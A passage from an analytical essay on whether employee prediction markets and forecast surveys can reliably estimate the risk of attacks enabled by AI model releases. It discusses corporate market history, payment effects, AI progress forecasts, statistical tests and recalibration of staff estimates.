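A survey of staff before a release has neither of these corrections. The engineers who built the safeguards resemble Google's project teams, and in a survey nobody can profit by betting against them. People who bet on whether an attack will happen within the year also won't quickly learn that they were wrong. Asking more people from the same team may not help much. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier paper on the Google data, found strong correlations between the trades of people who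 sat within a few feet of each other.

### Why companies stopped

Many companies nevertheless abandoned their markets after a trial. According to *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021), Hewlett-Packard's markets seem to have ended when its collaboration with Caltech did, and Google's ended when their main advocates left, although Google later started a new one. Yagudin and colleagues are more confident that the markets failed to catch on than they are about why. They suspect that the software was clumsy, that few questions were both useful to managers and attractive to traders, and that the forecasts embarrassed people. They also think academics have oversold the markets, which in published tests beat forecasting methods that are now decades old.

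Employees' bets can be useful when they embarrass management. Google employees bet heavily that the company would fail to hire a particular senior executive, and for six quarters they were right. Another executive joked to the staff, "I am shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company." Management then changed its plans and filled the post within the quarter.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management closed or restricted a market after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle. Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that executives may dislike having an early measure of a project that is going badly, or may already know about the problem and want to keep it from the rest of the staff. Google ran no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, because the results could have become inside information.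 An AI developer would have the same reasons to close a market that forecast an attack, so it would be wise to give an outside evaluator control of the schedule before the first question opens.

### Does the money matter?

These markets don't show how much payment affected the forecasts, because traders also saw each other's prices, learned their results and competed for status. Google offered the largest rewards, worth about $25–100 a quarter for each active trader, and its market had a clear optimism bias. Firm X's market had almost no bias and offered no money, but the firm also hand-picked its traders and asked them about events outside the company. Those differences, rather than the lack of prizes, may explain the low bias.

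*Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) made a cleaner comparison using the 2003–04 American football season. It found that prices on the website NewsFutures, where users bet play money on the games, were just as accurate as those on TradeSports, where customers bet real money. Siemroth recounts that two mock entrants in a forecasting contest, one copying prices from each kind of market, came sixth and eighth out of almost 2,000.

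Servan-Schreiber worked for NewsFutures and still makes a living from prediction markets, so he had an interest in the result. He still defends play-money markets in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026). They might plausibly work because people who start with equal amounts of play money can gain influence only by being right, whereas people in a real-money market may have influence simply because they are rich. The comparison shows that people will try hard without payment. But football fans have little reason to hide what they expect to happen in a game, so it leaves open whether payment would make a reluctant employee candid.

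A company may not need a market to get good forecasts. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports an experiment that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade on 261 geopolitical events or to state probabilities for them. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. But according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the best forecasts came from teams of up to 15 people who stated probabilities, once the researchers combined their answers with a statistical algorithm. The algorithm used each person's track record. Traders and non-traders both competed for places in a ranking, so the experiment did not test the effect of money.

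Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, had the same people trade in a market and state probabilities. Combining the stated probabilities with the market prices gave better forecasts than the prices alone, so people evidently knew things that the prices did not reflect. For a developer with a few dozen experts on its safeguards, stated probabilities are also more practical, since a market with so few traders can go days without a trade.

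Payment doesn't guarantee accuracy. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, collected paid sales forecasts from more than 6,000 American firms over five years. The forecasts were biased, contained predictable errors and were too precise, especially at smaller firms. The forecasters knew far more about their own firms' sales than an AI engineer knows about the criminals who might misuse a model.

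### Who has predicted AI progress?

AI staff might still be unusually good at forecasting AI, because they see new models months before the public does. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What they predicted would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18.

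Some of the misses were very large. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

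This is some evidence that people inside the companies have an advantage, but Todd's comparison is informal, and a chief executive is not a typical employee. Leaders also help bring about what they predict. An executive who predicts that a model will reach some level by June can assign more people and computing power to it, but nobody has that kind of control over what criminals do.

None of these comparisons scores employees of the leading developers as a separate group. The closest evidence comes from an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed since 2025. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that the median expert expected much less progress than company leaders did, and that there were no systematic differences between the beliefs of industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy professionals. But "industry" covers far more than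 the leading developers, and we can't infer from similar beliefs who will turn out to be right.

### From progress to harm

Someone can predict AI progress well and still be poor at predicting the harm it causes. The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* were mostly early in their careers and had some AI experience. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were almost as close on a test of AI research tasks, but they underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test.

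The forecasters' record on OpenAI's official risk levels was mixed. They gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Many forecasters had wrongly doubted that models could give useful help to non-experts. However, three questions are far too few to prove miscalibration. If the forecasters' probabilities were right and the events were independent, there was about a 12% chance that all three would happen.

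A risk level also measures what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause harm. An employee who is exactly right about the model could still be off by a factor of two on each of three other things: how many people will try an attack, how often the safeguards will fail, and how often an attacker who gets past them will succeed. If the true risk is 2%, their estimate could be anywhere from 0.25% to 16%.

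Knowing the subject also helps more on some questions than on others. In the persuasion tournament, experts did clearly better than superforecasters on three questions about language models' test results. Experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results the models reached, while superforecasters had given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. But the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally well across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which also covered subjects such as nuclear war and pandemics.

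### How many releases would it take?

The obvious check is to compare what staff say about releases with what happens afterwards. Suppose they put the risk of an attack at 2% for every release. If they are right, and the releases are independent, the chance of seeing no attack in *n* releases is

0.98^*n*.

Even if the true risk is zero, it would take 149 releases without an attack to reject an estimate of 2% at the usual 5% level. Rejecting an estimate of 1% would take 299 releases, and rejecting 0.2% would take almost 1,500. A developer with six major releases a year would need about 25 years to reach 149.

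The more dangerous mistake is to say 2% when the risk is really 6%. If the risk were 2%, 149 releases would lead to about three attacks on average, and to seven or more only 3% of the time. A company could therefore reject the 2% estimate after seven attacks. If the risk were 6%, the company would have about an 80% chance of catching the mistake this way, but only after seven attacks that each did over $100 million of damage.

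Real releases are also not independent, because successive models often share safeguards and face the same criminals. In an extreme case, the 149 releases might fall into 30 groups, where either every release in a group leads to an attack or none does. At a 2% risk per group, the chance of no attack would be 0.98^30, or about 55%, so seeing no attacks would be almost no help in judging whether 2% was right. Asking more employees doesn't solve the problem, because 16 forecasts about one release can still be checked against only one outcome.

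### Scoring staff on questions that resolve quickly

Forecasts on near-term questions can be checked sooner. Each month a developer could ask staff whether an outside team will break a certain filter, whether a model will exceed a given score on a test, or whether more than ten users will find a way around a safeguard. Twenty questions a month would give 240 results a year, enough to test calibration. If staff gave each of 100 events a 10% chance and 20 happened, luck would be an unlikely explanation, as long as the questions were largely independent.

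AI systems now provide a cheap baseline for judging employees' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* covers AI results on one standard set of questions, and Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. If employees who have read confidential test results can't beat an AI system without access to them, paying for their near-term forecasts adds little. Alexander adds that forecasters still need to learn how AI's skill declines on less conventional questions. The chance of a new kind of attack is one such question. A developer should also hesitate to have a model forecast whether the developer will lose control of it.

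Once staff have a track record, the company can correct their answers, which forecasters call recalibration. Suppose that events they gave 10% happened 20% of the time, and events they gave 30% happened 40% of the time, with 100 questions in each group. A common method fits a straight line to the log-odds,

ln[*q*/(1 − *q*)] = *a* + *b* ln[*r*/(1 − *r*)],

where *r* is the staff's answer and *q* is the corrected probability. Here *a* is about 0.21 and *b* about 0.73. The line passes exactly through both results, and it turns an answer of 2% into about 7%.

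A simpler correction multiplies the odds of every answer by 1.87. It turns 10% into 17% and 30% into 44%, which also fits the results within the error expected from 100 questions. But it turns 2% into just under 4%. The near-term record can't show which correction is better, because it contains no answers near 2%. The gap between 4% and 7% comes entirely from an assumption about how people's errors on ordinary questions extend to questions about rare events.

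The company could narrow the gap by asking hundreds of questions about unlikely but minor failures, such as whether a particular filter will go down in a given week. If staff give each of 300 such failures a 2% chance, about six should happen, and 18 would be strong evidence that staff underestimate small probabilities. The company would still have to extrapolate from broken filters to criminal attacks. Owning shares, loyalty and career worries can distort staff's estimates of the risk from a release but hardly affect their estimates of routine faults, so a correction based on routine faults would not account for that distortion.
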